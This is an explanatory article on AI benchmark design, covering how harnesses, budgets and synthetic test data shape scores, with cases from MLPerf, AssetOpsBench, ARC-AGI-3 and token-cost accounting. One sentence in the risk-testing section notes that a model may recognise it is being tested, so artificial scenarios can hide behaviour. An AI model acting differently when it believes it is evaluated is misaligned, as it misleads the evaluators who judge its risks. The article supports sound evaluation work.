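# Category Design and Synthetic Test Data in AI Benchmarks

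## What a benchmark score compares, and on what data

An AI benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers, companies and governments use to compare AI systems. Most current benchmarks test systems built on large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, and that now answer questions, write software and operate other programs. The simplest benchmarks are what *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls "a curated selection of questions and answers". Others give the system a task to do on a computer, such as fixing a fault in a program, and then check whether the fix works.

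*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a wider phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, which counts only answers equal to the stored ones. Since hardly anyone needs a machine to solve these particular problems, they matter as a sample of the much larger set that someone could have written, and any claim about reasoning depends on how well they represent that set.

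### The model and the system

A language model on its own turns text into text. The harness is the software that gives the model tasks, carries its notes and tool calls from step to step, and collects its answers. On a long task, the harness runs a loop. It combines the instructions, the task, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far into one text, which the model continues. If the continuation contains a tool call, such as a web search, the harness runs it and adds the result to the record. If the continuation is garbled, the harness may prompt the model again. The harness shortens the record when it grows too long, and eventually stops the loop and passes the answer on for scoring.

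*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that each of these steps is a design choice. The model has no memory of earlier steps except what the harness gives back to it. A harness that drops an error message from the record can make a model fail even when it would have known how to handle the error. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) therefore treats a benchmark score as the result of the model and harness together.

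The system under test is everything that produces the scored answer: the model, its harness, its tools and its settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers. Many papers call the harness a scaffold and the whole combination an agent. Leaderboards often credit the result to the model alone. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) objects that the result belongs to the harness and the environment as a whole, with the model as one component among several. Some benchmark designers therefore compare complete systems rather than models alone, as in *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), where AI agents build climate models.

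The distinction between the model and the harness matters less on short tests, though it never disappears entirely. When a model answers a single multiple-choice question without tools, the harness does little and the score depends almost entirely on the model. Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to long tasks with many steps. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one of them accepts shorter texts or stores the model's numbers at lower precision.

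### One model, four scores

Suppose a railway company wants an assistant to work out refunds. (This example and all its figures are invented.) The company builds a benchmark of 200 items, each consisting of a passenger's message and the booking record. The correct answer is the sum the company owes, and the scoring rule accepts only that exact sum. The company then tests one model four times.

| Run | Budget per message | Tools | Test messages | Correct out of 200 |
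|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 tokens | none | written by a language model | 112 (56%) |
| B | 8,000 tokens | none | written by a language model | 136 (68%) |
| C | 8,000 tokens | rulebook search, calculator | written by a language model | 164 (82%) |
| D | 8,000 tokens | rulebook search, calculator | sent by passengers | 122 (61%) |

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. In run A, the model can write at most 1,000 tokens per message. That is too few for the harder cases, which combine a missed connection with a discount card and a partly used return ticket, so the model stops mid-answer or guesses. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it gets 24 more answers right. Adding the search tool and the calculator gives another 28 correct answers.

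Run D uses the same budget and tools as before and changes only the messages. For the earlier runs, the company had asked another language model to write typical refund requests. Each request covered one journey, gave the right dates and ended with a plain question. The messages in run D come from the company's own inbox. Passengers mix up two journeys, misremember the date or write three paragraphs about the state of the toilets, and the system gets 42 answers wrong that it had been getting right.

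All of these runs use the same model. Suppose a rival model gets 140 answers correct under the rules of run B. The company can learn about the two models only by comparing that score with the 136 from run B. The rival is ahead by four messages, a lead that a repeat of the test could easily reverse. Compared with the 164 from run C, the rival would look clearly worse. Of all these figures, only run D's comes from the messages that the assistant will actually receive.

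Anyone who designs a benchmark or relies on one has to decide which results can be ranked together and what they can infer about real use from results on synthetic items.

### Categories and budgets

A category is a group of entries that a benchmark ranks together because they obey the same rules. Benchmark suites also call it a track, division or league. For instance, MLPerf, an industry suite that measures the speed of AI hardware and software, has a closed and an open division. Benchmarks need categories because a metric can rank entries only if they were measured in similar circumstances and under similar constraints. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer et al., 2025) proposes defining a benchmark by its constraints as well as its dataset, task and metric.

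The most important constraint for language models is the budget, the limit on what a system may use for a task or a run. A benchmark can set it in tokens, money, time, memory or attempts. A token limit favours a large model that uses few tokens over a small one that uses many, even though the small one may cost less to run. If a system gets ten attempts and passes when any of them succeeds, the test measures whether it can solve the problem at least once in ten attempts, but a customer with one request wants to know how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

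Most of these limits concern inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while it answers. Training is finished before the test begins, but whoever runs the test decides how much inference compute each system gets, sometimes without noticing, by leaving a default setting in place.

Limited access to a model also limits what a category can hold fixed. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) other people can download and run, though the developer may keep the training code and data private. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a somewhat stricter definition of the term, which also requires the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The paper defines a closed model as a system that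 takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text, and gives ChatGPT in a browser as the example. The hidden procedure may include several models and extra processing before and after them. A test of such a product therefore measures the whole system, however the leaderboard labels it, and an outsider cannot separate the components to find out which one produced the score.

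### From real to synthetic test data

Real test data are items that come from actual use, or that people wrote for some purpose other than the test. Synthetic test data are items that a program, a simulator or a language model made for the test. (Supercomputing has an older and narrower sense of the word. There, as von Laszewski and colleagues explain, a synthetic benchmark simulates the typical workload of a community of users, while an application benchmark represents a real program from start to finish.)

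The two definitions mark the ends of a range, and much test data falls between them. Bean and colleagues sort benchmark tasks by how closely they resemble real use. Writing a database query from a request in ordinary language might be a complete real-world task. Shopping tasks are partly real if real people supplied the errands but the system carries them out on a mock website. Exam-style science questions are only representative, and questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe are entirely constructed.

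Different benchmark items are real in different respects. A human-written exam question has a real origin, since a person composed it, usually for students. But that does not make it a good sample of how people use AI systems. Nobody who puts the question to an AI system needs the answer, and its original purpose still shapes its content. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success there would not predict success with larger numbers.

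A test item can pair a real document, such as a tenancy agreement, with a question written by a language model. The agreement has the odd clauses and bad drafting of actual agreements, but the question is only the model's approximation of what a tenant would ask. Replaying a real conversation preserves more of the real exchange, because the user's messages are genuine up to a chosen point, where the system under test writes the next reply in place of the one the user received. The user never sees the new reply, so the test cannot measure anything that depends on what happens afterwards.

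Designers make items up for several good reasons. A generated item can come with a correct answer by construction, it exposes no one's private messages, and it can be replaced if it leaks into training data. It can also describe situations that are rare in practice or that nobody wants to wait for. The drawback is uncertain external validity, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines as whether results under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. In the railway example, results generalised poorly, falling from 82% on the tidy messages to 61% on the real ones. The company could detect this drop only because it had an inbox of real messages for comparison.

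### Three uses of a score

People run and read benchmarks for different reasons. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names developers, outside evaluators and organisations that deploy AI, and mentions purchasing among the decisions at stake. It also states that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of evaluation. The main aims are choosing a product, measuring research progress and judging risk, and each favours a different design of categories and data.

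A benchmark for choosing a product should rank whole systems, because that is what buyers will use. Vendors should enter their own harnesses, since buyers get those too, and categories should group entries by price and waiting time. Zhang and colleagues note that people interpret the same agent score as a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress and a guide to deployment, and argue that only the last interpretation is well defined without further work to separate model from harness. The test data should be the buyer's own requests or something close to them. The metric also depends on the buyer. A firm that screens job applications with an AI system may care most about not missing strong candidates or about not advancing weak ones, and these two priorities can produce different rankings of the same products.

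A researcher testing whether a new training method works, by contrast, needs to keep everything else the same, including the harness, budget, tools and items. Synthetic items often suit this purpose because a designer can make them test mainly one skill and vary their difficulty in steps. The drawback is that a shared harness or prompt may suit one model and hamper another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore says that scoring should always be the same for all models, but that how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the goal, since a prompt that works badly with a model is poor evidence of what the model could do.

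An evaluator judging risk, such as whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, mainly wants to know what a capable and persistent misuser could get out of it. A low score under a small budget and a plain harness is weak evidence of safety, because a misuser doesn't have to follow the category's rules. The category should allow generous budgets and a harness tuned to the model, and the report should state whether the developer's safeguards were on or off. Averages matter less here than they do to a buyer, because a system can have a high average even if it behaves disastrously in one case out of 1,000.

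Data for risk tests are the hardest to get, because many of the events in question are rare or have never happened, and an evaluator cannot let a system attack a real hospital to see whether it would. Much of the test material therefore has to be synthetic. Synthetic data are tolerable for testing what a system can do, since an exploit that works on a faithful copy of a network is evidence of skill. They are more of a problem for testing what a system tends to do in ordinary use. An artificial scenario may prompt behaviour that real users would never see, or hide behaviour that they would, especially since a model may recognise that it is being tested. A regulator who wants to test both in one system needs invented scenarios for its dangerous skills and data much closer to real conversations for its everyday behaviour.

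## Deciding what each category holds fixed

The first step in designing a category is to write down the question its ranking should answer. That question has to be more specific than "Which system is best?" The railway company from the earlier example could ask "Which model works out refunds most accurately when every model has the same rulebook search, calculator and 8,000 tokens?" or "Which finished product works out the most refunds correctly for under five pence a message?" It could use the same 200 messages for both questions, but each would need its own rules.

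The designer then lists everything that could change the score, from the model and the harness to the scoring rule, and decides how to handle each item. Whatever the question is about must be free to vary. Anything else that could plausibly change the score should be the same for every entrant, because otherwise nobody can tell what caused a difference. The company would therefore supply the harness itself when comparing models, but when comparing products it would cap the price and let vendors choose their own harnesses. For things the designer can't control, such as the hardware on which a vendor runs its model, the rules can only require entrants to report them.

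### How MLPerf Inference divides its entries

MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf Inference, describes it on its results page, *MLPerf Inference*, as a test of how fast systems process inputs with a trained model. The competitors are mainly hardware and software companies, so the model must stay fixed while the machine varies. Leaderboards for language models usually do the reverse. There are about two rounds a year, and *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Inference v6.1 Submission* (Lee, 2026) dates the results of the latest, 6.1, to September 16, 2026.

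In the closed division, every entrant must use the same model as the reference implementation, which is MLCommons' own version of the benchmark. Entrants may rewrite the code to suit their chips, and much of the competition is over how well they do this. AIwire (2025) adds that each benchmark's specification also fixes the input data, how entrants prepare them for the model, and the accuracy a system must reach. In the open division, entrants may use a different model or retrain the reference one. David Kanter of MLCommons noted in slides from 2021 that an open model may differ greatly or only slightly from the reference, and that entrants should describe the difference. Because the difference can vary so much, a buyer learns very little from the label "open" alone.

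The accuracy requirement limits how much accuracy an entrant can give up for speed. A chip runs a model faster if it stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, a technique called quantization, but the answers may get worse. The MLCommons submission rules in force in 2024 put the minimum accuracy into the names of some benchmarks. An entry under a name ending in "-99" had to reach 99% of the target accuracy, and one under "-99.9" had to reach 99.9%. If the target were 90% correct answers (an invented figure), the minimums would be 89.1% and 89.91% respectively. Dell Technologies, writing about a round in 2022, explains that closed entrants could calibrate a model for quantization but not retrain it. Open entrants had no minimum, but they had to report their accuracy and their latency, the time a system takes to respond.

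Speed also depends on how requests arrive, so MLPerf has four load scenarios. In each, a standard program sends requests to the system in a set pattern. The table is based on an earlier edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*.

| Scenario | How requests arrive | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Single stream | one at a time, each after the previous answer | time per answer |
| Multiple stream | eight inputs together, the next eight after the previous answer | time per group of eight |
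| Server | at random intervals, as from many users | highest request rate at which the system still meets a time limit |
| Offline | all at the start | inputs processed per second |

Offline resembles a company labelling a million stored photographs overnight, while Server resembles a chatbot. An Offline system can keep its chip busy by gathering inputs into large batches, but a Server system can't wait long for a batch to fill because users are waiting. A machine can therefore do very well in one scenario and only moderately well in the other. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) reports that the scenarios came from a survey of MLPerf's customers and vendors, and that performance can vary drastically between them. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025), MLCommons responded to community demand in round 5.1 by expanding an interactive scenario,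 which has tighter limits on waiting time.

MLPerf also classifies systems by availability. A system counts as Available if customers can buy all its components or rent them in the cloud. A Preview system must qualify as Available in the next round. Experimental and in-house machines go under Research, Development or Internal (RDI). Buyers can use these classes to see whether they can get a fast machine. The classes don't make the measurement fairer, since a prototype's speed is as real as any other system's. When Nvidia first showed its H100 chip in the suite, it was up to 4.5 times as fast as systems built on the older A100, but HPCwire's *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference* (2022) lists it as Preview, so a company that needed hardware that month could not order it.

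Entrants also label each system as datacenter or edge. Edge systems run near the source of their data, such as in a factory or a camera. Machines can be any size, and the results table lists the number of processors and accelerators (chips specialised for AI work) beside each score. Entrants who report power consumption must measure it for the whole system at the wall socket rather than cite a chip's rated power.

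MLCommons relies on submitters to enforce its rules. Under the 2024 rules, every submitting organisation has a representative on the review committee. Submitters examine one another's entries and have about a week to file objections. The committee then rules on the objections, and submitters correct their work before publication. If discussion fails, the submitters vote, with one vote per organisation, even on objections to their own entries. The committee can let a fault stand for one round if it changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking. Submitters have the expertise and motive to find shortcuts in one another's code, but much less reason to object to a shortcut they all use. Because the deliberations are confidential, outsiders cannot see which objections the committee rejected.

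### When an open entry claims to meet the closed rules

In round 5.1, in September 2025, AMD entered its MI355X chip in the open division with Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta. In its technical account, AMD says it ran only the Offline scenario but otherwise kept to the closed division's constraints, and it invites readers to compare the result with closed ones. *Accelerating Generative AI*, an AMD marketing post, claims that the results satisfied all the rules for closed entries. The post also cites a 2.7-fold gain over an earlier AMD chip in the Server scenario, which AMD had not entered, according to the technical account.

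AMD made its case more carefully in round 6.0, in April 2026, in a text published on the trade site Digital Terminal as *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves Over 1M Tokens/Sec in MLPerf 6.0 AI Benchmark*. This time the model was Wan 2.2, which turns text into video. A closed entry for that benchmark needs both the Offline and Single Stream scenarios, and AMD had run only Single Stream, so its entry went into the open division. AMD argued that the run itself had met the closed rules and that the score was therefore directly comparable with closed scores.

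AMD has a point, because two Single Stream scores are comparable if the model, data, accuracy and load are the same, whether or not both companies also ran Offline. The open division gives an entry like this one the same label as entries that use a retrained or entirely different model. MLCommons does allow comparisons across the divisions, but its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who makes one to identify every way the open result fails to qualify as closed. AMD did so for Wan 2.2 when it named the missing scenario. The marketing claim about round 5.1 is harder to defend, since most datacenter benchmarks require both Server and Offline runs in the closed division.

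But the requirement to run every scenario matters, because a company that can pick its scenarios will tend to publish the flattering ones. By AMD's own figures for another comparison in round 6.0, its MI355X platform reached 91% of the performance of an Nvidia B300 system in Offline but only 82% in Server. If AMD had published only the Offline result, its deficit would have looked half as large as it was in Server. An open entry is also less certain to comply with the closed rules, because the review only has to check it against the open ones. A Principled Technologies report commissioned by AMD advises against presenting open results as like-for-like comparisons with closed results. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found the whole of round 6.0 only partially comparable, since Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different configurations and scenarios and each chose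 the numbers that suited it.

A buyer who cares only about Single Stream speed on Wan 2.2 can reasonably use AMD's score after checking the model and the accuracy. The score doesn't show how the system performs under other loads. MLCommons could remove most of the ambiguity by adding a separate label for entries that follow the closed rules but lack a scenario.

### Freezing one half of an agent

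MLPerf holds the model fixed to compare machines. The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge, a contest at an Indian data science conference, also held the model fixed, but to compare parts of a harness. Its tasks involve maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers, and include diagnosing faults and writing work orders. A system in the contest first divides the request into steps and assigns them to four specialised agents. An executor then carries out this plan.

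*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes the challenge's two tracks. In the planning track, the organisers froze the executor and let entrants edit only the code that produces the plan, chiefly its prompt. In the execution track, they froze the planning prompt and let entrants change how the system carries out the plan, such as by running steps in parallel or recovering when one fails. All entries used the same model (Llama 3 70B), the same four agents and the same software environment.

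All entries in the planning track use the same model and executor, so any difference in their scores must come from the planning code, apart from what Patel and colleagues call residual variation, such as differences in how teams packaged their entries and details of the scorer. A contest between complete, freely built agents would have ranked them without showing whether the winner succeeded because of its planning or its execution. Separate tracks also let the organisers see what kind of engineering helped. The best execution entries mostly added safeguards, such as cleaning up responses and falling back to a simpler method after a failure, and included little new architecture.

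The design could not show how well a team's planner and executor work together, because the two never ran together. A team might, for example, write plans that only its own executor can exploit. The organisers nevertheless combined the tracks into one final score, with 40% of the weight on planning and 60% on execution. Smart Maintenance Crew won by 0.227 points without coming first in either track. Among the 11 fully ranked teams, two others shared the best planning score, and the team with the best execution score finished ninth. With equal weights, the runner-up would have won. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of the track weights and the scaling of a minor scoring term, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

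Freezing components does not make up for a small test, either. Entrants worked on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then tested their best entries on 11 hidden ones, so each scenario was worth about nine points out of 100. For planning, the public and hidden rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For execution, the correlation was −0.13. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance. That is a little strong, because with only 13 teams, chance could easily hide a moderate relation.

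### ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with a baseline from human testers. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same set of unpublished games.

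The two harnesses differ in how the model retains information during a game that can last hundreds of moves. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses what to write in its visible notes and carries them forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each model's developer built. For Astra, private reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see persists from one request to the next, and the system compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

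| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline figure is the best score in its column, so the figures come from different effort levels. The gap between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 45 points when both use high effort. Reasoning effort strongly affects scores in the Standard harness but hardly changes them in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with a little. On the games that Astra solved with both setups, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens than the Standard runs.

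OpenAI had criticised the benchmark's harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to make sense of the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because it trains its models with them and uses them in its own products. The argument is convincing for a customer of those products. It also has some force for the comparison with people, since human players remember why they made their last move.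 In line with this view, OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented 99.9% as the model's score and as the benchmark's ceiling.

ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the aids its developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now provides for labelling the two scores and reporting them separately. The organisation calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI, and points out that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

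ARC Prize is right to keep the two scores separate. The 62.7% is better for ranking Astra against other companies' models, though it doesn't measure reasoning alone. A model trained to rely on retained reasoning loses more in the Standard harness than one that learned to keep good notes. The 62.7% therefore reflects how well Astra plays from its own notes, while the 99.9% reflects Astra together with OpenAI's memory system.

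Mixing the categories led to a widely repeated error. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement. The closest thing to an adapter score for Sol is OpenAI's 38.3%, but that comes from the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the unpublished set. TNW also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If entrants could use any harness, several models might score near the top, and the ranking would be little help in telling them apart.

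ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness that let the model write and run its own code. Astra built maze solvers and other small programs for individual games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together and notes that its human testers had no such tools. Separating results with and without tools is sensible in a benchmark that compares machines with people, but a company that wants to automate a task may want a model that can write its own maze solver.

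### How many categories to have

Each new distinction multiplies the number of possible rankings. Two divisions, three availability classes and two scenarios allow 12 rankings for one MLPerf datacenter benchmark, and MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* counts only 24 organisations in all of round 6.0, so a company can easily end up with no rival. Red Hat candidly labels several of its own results from that round "Unique and non-comparable", and first place for those results would have been meaningless. Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* notes that only Nvidia's platform had results for every model in the round it covered. Finer divisions can still be useful. HPCwire observed in 2022, when the suite had gained a network division, that more divisions permit closer comparisons but make the results harder to read.

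Extra categories also make more work for entrants. In the AssetOpsBench challenge, 149 teams registered, 24 scored above zero, and only 11 had results in both tracks, which a full ranking required. The platform's checks were also an obstacle, and almost 18% of all attempts failed them. But organizers of a small contest that requires entries in two tracks should expect to rank far fewer teams than register.

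A designer who uses too few categories ranks unlike systems together, and entrants compete on whatever the rules happen not to fix. If ARC-AGI-3 had used a single leaderboard that allowed any harness, OpenAI could have gained 37 points without changing its model.

A trial before the first round can settle most decisions about merging and splitting:

1. Write the question for each proposed category next to the others. If two categories have the same question, merge them and show the difference as a column in the results table, as MLPerf does with the number of chips.
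2. Run four or five varied systems under both sets of rules, several times each. If their order changes by more than repeated runs can explain, keep the categories apart. If both the order and the scores stay the same, merge them. If the scores shift but the order holds, one ranking is enough, provided that every entrant in it follows the same set of rules.
3. Estimate how many independent entrants each category will attract. With fewer than about three, publish the scores and their conditions but declare no winner. (Three is a rule of thumb. The point is that someone has to be able to lose.)
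4. Avoid merging categories through a weighted total unless the intended users can say what the weights should be. Set the weights before any results arrive, and publish how often the winner changes under other reasonable choices.
5. Change categories only between rounds, and rerun a few old systems under the new rules, so that a jump in the scores does not pass for progress.

ARC Prize's evidence is still incomplete on the second test. Astra's results show that the choice of harness can change a score enormously, which is reason enough to label every score with its harness. But one model's results can't show whether the ranking changes too, because that depends on how much other companies' models gain from their own adapters. AMD's incomplete entries already fail the first test. An entry that follows the closed rules in one scenario measures the same thing as a closed entry in that scenario,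 while a retrained model measures something different, so the open division is a candidate for splitting. The extra label would require no additional runs from entrants.

Organisers' capacity also limits the number of benchmarks. Under MLCommons' 2024 rules, a working group first decides how many it can handle in a round. It may add at most two and normally aims for one or none. The suggested timetable starts 28 weeks before entries are due.

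## Setting limits on compute, time and memory

Whether a benchmark limits time or money can matter as much as how strict the limit is. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) tested nine language models on 160 bookkeeping tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 22 minutes per run on average, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 took 81. In a separate experiment with a limit of $50 per task, Fable used $32.36 on average and Muse Spark used $5.25. A 30-minute limit would have stopped most of Muse Spark's runs, while a $10 limit would have restricted mainly Fable. A firm whose customers are waiting for an answer should test under a time limit, but a firm that does its books overnight may care only about cost.

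| Unit | What it limits | Who gains | How organisers enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | the machine the entry runs on | entrants who tune their code to that machine | run every entry on the same machine |
| Wall-clock time | how long a user waits | fast models, and programs that use many processors at once | stop the run at the deadline |
| CPU time | the total work of all processors | programs that waste little work | add up the time used on every core |
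| Memory | the size of the model and its stored data | small models, and programs that recalculate instead of storing | have the operating system stop the job |
| Tokens | the text a model reads and writes | expensive models that need little text | count tokens before and after each call |
| Money | the bill at a stated price list | cheap models | convert to tokens, or add up the charges |
| Attempts | tries at a task, or entries per team | reliable systems, if the limit is low | count submissions |

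Organisers can enforce limits on hardware, CPU time and memory only if they run the entries themselves. With a closed model, they send text to the developer's servers and can't see how many processors are used to produce the answer. They can still limit tokens, money, wall-clock time and attempts. Wall-clock time is the least repeatable of these, because the same model may answer more slowly when its servers are busy.

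### Converting between tokens and money

Developers usually charge several times as much for a token that the model writes (output) as for one that it reads (input). Agents can still spend more on input, because the harness sends the whole record again at every step. Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 500 tokens and makes 20 calls, writing 1,000 tokens each time, and the harness adds nothing else to the record. The first call has 500 input tokens, the second 1,500 and the twentieth 19,500. In total, the model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000. At $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, the run costs $0.24:

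- Input: 200,000 × $0.75 / 1,000,000 = $0.15
- Output: 20,000 × $4.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.09

A designer who wants a single token count can convert this cost into output-equivalent tokens, the number of output tokens the same money would buy. At $4.50 per million output tokens, $0.24 buys about 53,300. A quicker method is to count each input token as a sixth of an output token, since input tokens cost $0.75 per million.

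Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, used this unit, at these prices, to compare two harnesses for the model GPT-5.4 mini on questions about financial reports. One harness makes a single call, while the other also plans, checks and repairs its answers. They tested both at 14 budgets from 250 to 42,000 output-equivalent tokens. They round the weight of an input token from a sixth to 0.17, which would only change the 53,300 in the example to 54,000. A larger ambiguity is whether the limit uses this weight at all. They write that they weight input tokens, but their formula for the limit simply adds input and output tokens.

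The difference is large at small budgets. In the single-call harness, an answer can have up to 256 output tokens, which leaves 744 of a 1,000-token budget for the prompt. The prompt can be 744 tokens long if input tokens count in full, or almost 4,400 if each counts as 0.17, which is enough for several more passages from a report. The more elaborate harness overtook the simple one somewhere between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, so anyone applying that finding to another model needs to know which rule the software followed.

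Output-equivalent tokens are suitable for comparing two harnesses around one model, but not for comparing models with different prices. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same run costs $1.50, more than six times as much as before. Dividing by the output price gives 60,000 output-equivalent tokens, only an eighth more than before. Raw token counts are also hard to compare across models, because models split text differently and the same page can take more tokens for one model than for another.

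To compare models at equal cost, Benchek and colleagues set a budget in dollars and convert it into a token allowance for each model. They assume that 90% of the tokens will be input and 10% output. If *B* is the budget in dollars, and *p* and *c* are the prices per million input and output tokens, then:

allowance in millions of tokens = *B* / (0.9*p* + 0.1*c*)

If 90% of tokens are input and 10% are output, a million tokens cost $1.125 at prices of $0.75 and $4.50 per million, so $5 buys about 4.4 million. At $5 and $25, a million tokens cost $7, so $5 buys about 0.7 million. The same formula reproduces the allowances that Benchek and colleagues set for $5, which were 357,140 tokens for Claude Fable 5, at $10 and $50 per million, and 3,225,800 for Muse Spark, at $1.25 and $4.25. Their main leaderboard instead limits each task to 5 million tokens, which at the same 90:10 ratio cost $70 for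 Fable and $7.75 for Muse Spark.

The formula is only as accurate as the assumed proportion. With the allowance of 4.4 million tokens for $5, the bill is only $3.50 if 99% of the tokens are input, but $8.33 if 30% are output. A model that writes at length can therefore exceed the dollar limit while staying within its token allowance. Organisers can avoid this by adding up the actual charges after each call, counting input and output separately. They would also need to decide how to treat discounts, since many developers charge less for input that their servers have recently processed. Benchek and colleagues use the highest rate where a developer has several.

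Prices also change. If a developer halves its prices, its model gets twice as many tokens for the same money, and its score may rise even though the model is no better. This is fine in a guide for buyers, who do get more for their money, but misleading in a chart of technical progress. Either way, the rules should include a dated price list.

### Stopping a model at its limit

Token limits are harder to apply than to state, because nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has written it. Before each call, Nolasque and colleagues' software counts the tokens in the prompt and reserves enough for an answer of the maximum length. It refuses the call if the total exceeds the remaining budget. Otherwise, it releases any unused tokens after the model answers. This guarantees that no run exceeds its limit, but it also blocks some calls that would have fitted, because most answers are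 shorter than the maximum. Organisers should therefore publish the maximum answer length as part of the budget rule.

Benchek and colleagues tell the model how many tokens it has left at every step. When the tokens run out, they give it one more turn to hand in an answer, and they score the run as zero if it doesn't. They also tried removing the limit for three models, and all three did slightly better with it. They attribute this to the visible budget making the models settle on an answer instead of exploring further. If that is right, telling a model its budget changes how it works, and two benchmarks with the same limit may not be comparable if only one announces it. If a product will run under a fixed limit and tell the model what that limit is, the test should do the same.

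The leaderboard runs are also limited to 500 steps, where a step is one turn by the model. A turn can contain several tool calls. In one run that Benchek and colleagues describe, Muse Spark made 41 calls in 19 turns. A step limit favours models that do more in each turn, so it is mainly useful for stopping runs that keep repeating themselves without making progress.

### Time and memory on the organisers' machines

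Contests between logic and planning programs have limited time and memory for much longer than language-model benchmarks have. The SAT Competition compares solvers, which are programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true. The International Planning Competition compares programs that find a sequence of actions leading to a goal, such as delivering every parcel with two lorries. The limits below come from the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* (2026) and the International Planning Competition's *Learning Track* (2023).

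| Track | Time per problem | Memory | Processors | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT main, 2026 | 5,000 seconds | 32 GB | a 76-core machine shared by eight problems at a time | none |
| SAT parallel, 2026 | 1,000 seconds, wall-clock | 256 GB | 64 virtual cores | none |
| Planning with learning, 2023 | 30 minutes | 8 GiB | one core, no graphics processor | 24 hours and 32 GiB per type of problem |

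The SAT tracks show how far wall-clock time can diverge from computation. The main track is for sequential solvers, which do one step at a time, so they use one core for up to 5,000 seconds per problem, or 5,000 core-seconds. The parallel track has a limit of 1,000 seconds and provides 64 virtual cores. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, the research group whose solver won that track, counts these as 32 physical cores, which allows up to 32,000 core-seconds. The cloud track had a limit of 200 seconds, and Codel (2026) describes its setup as 100 machines with eight cores each. That allows 160,000 core-seconds, 32 times as many as the main track.

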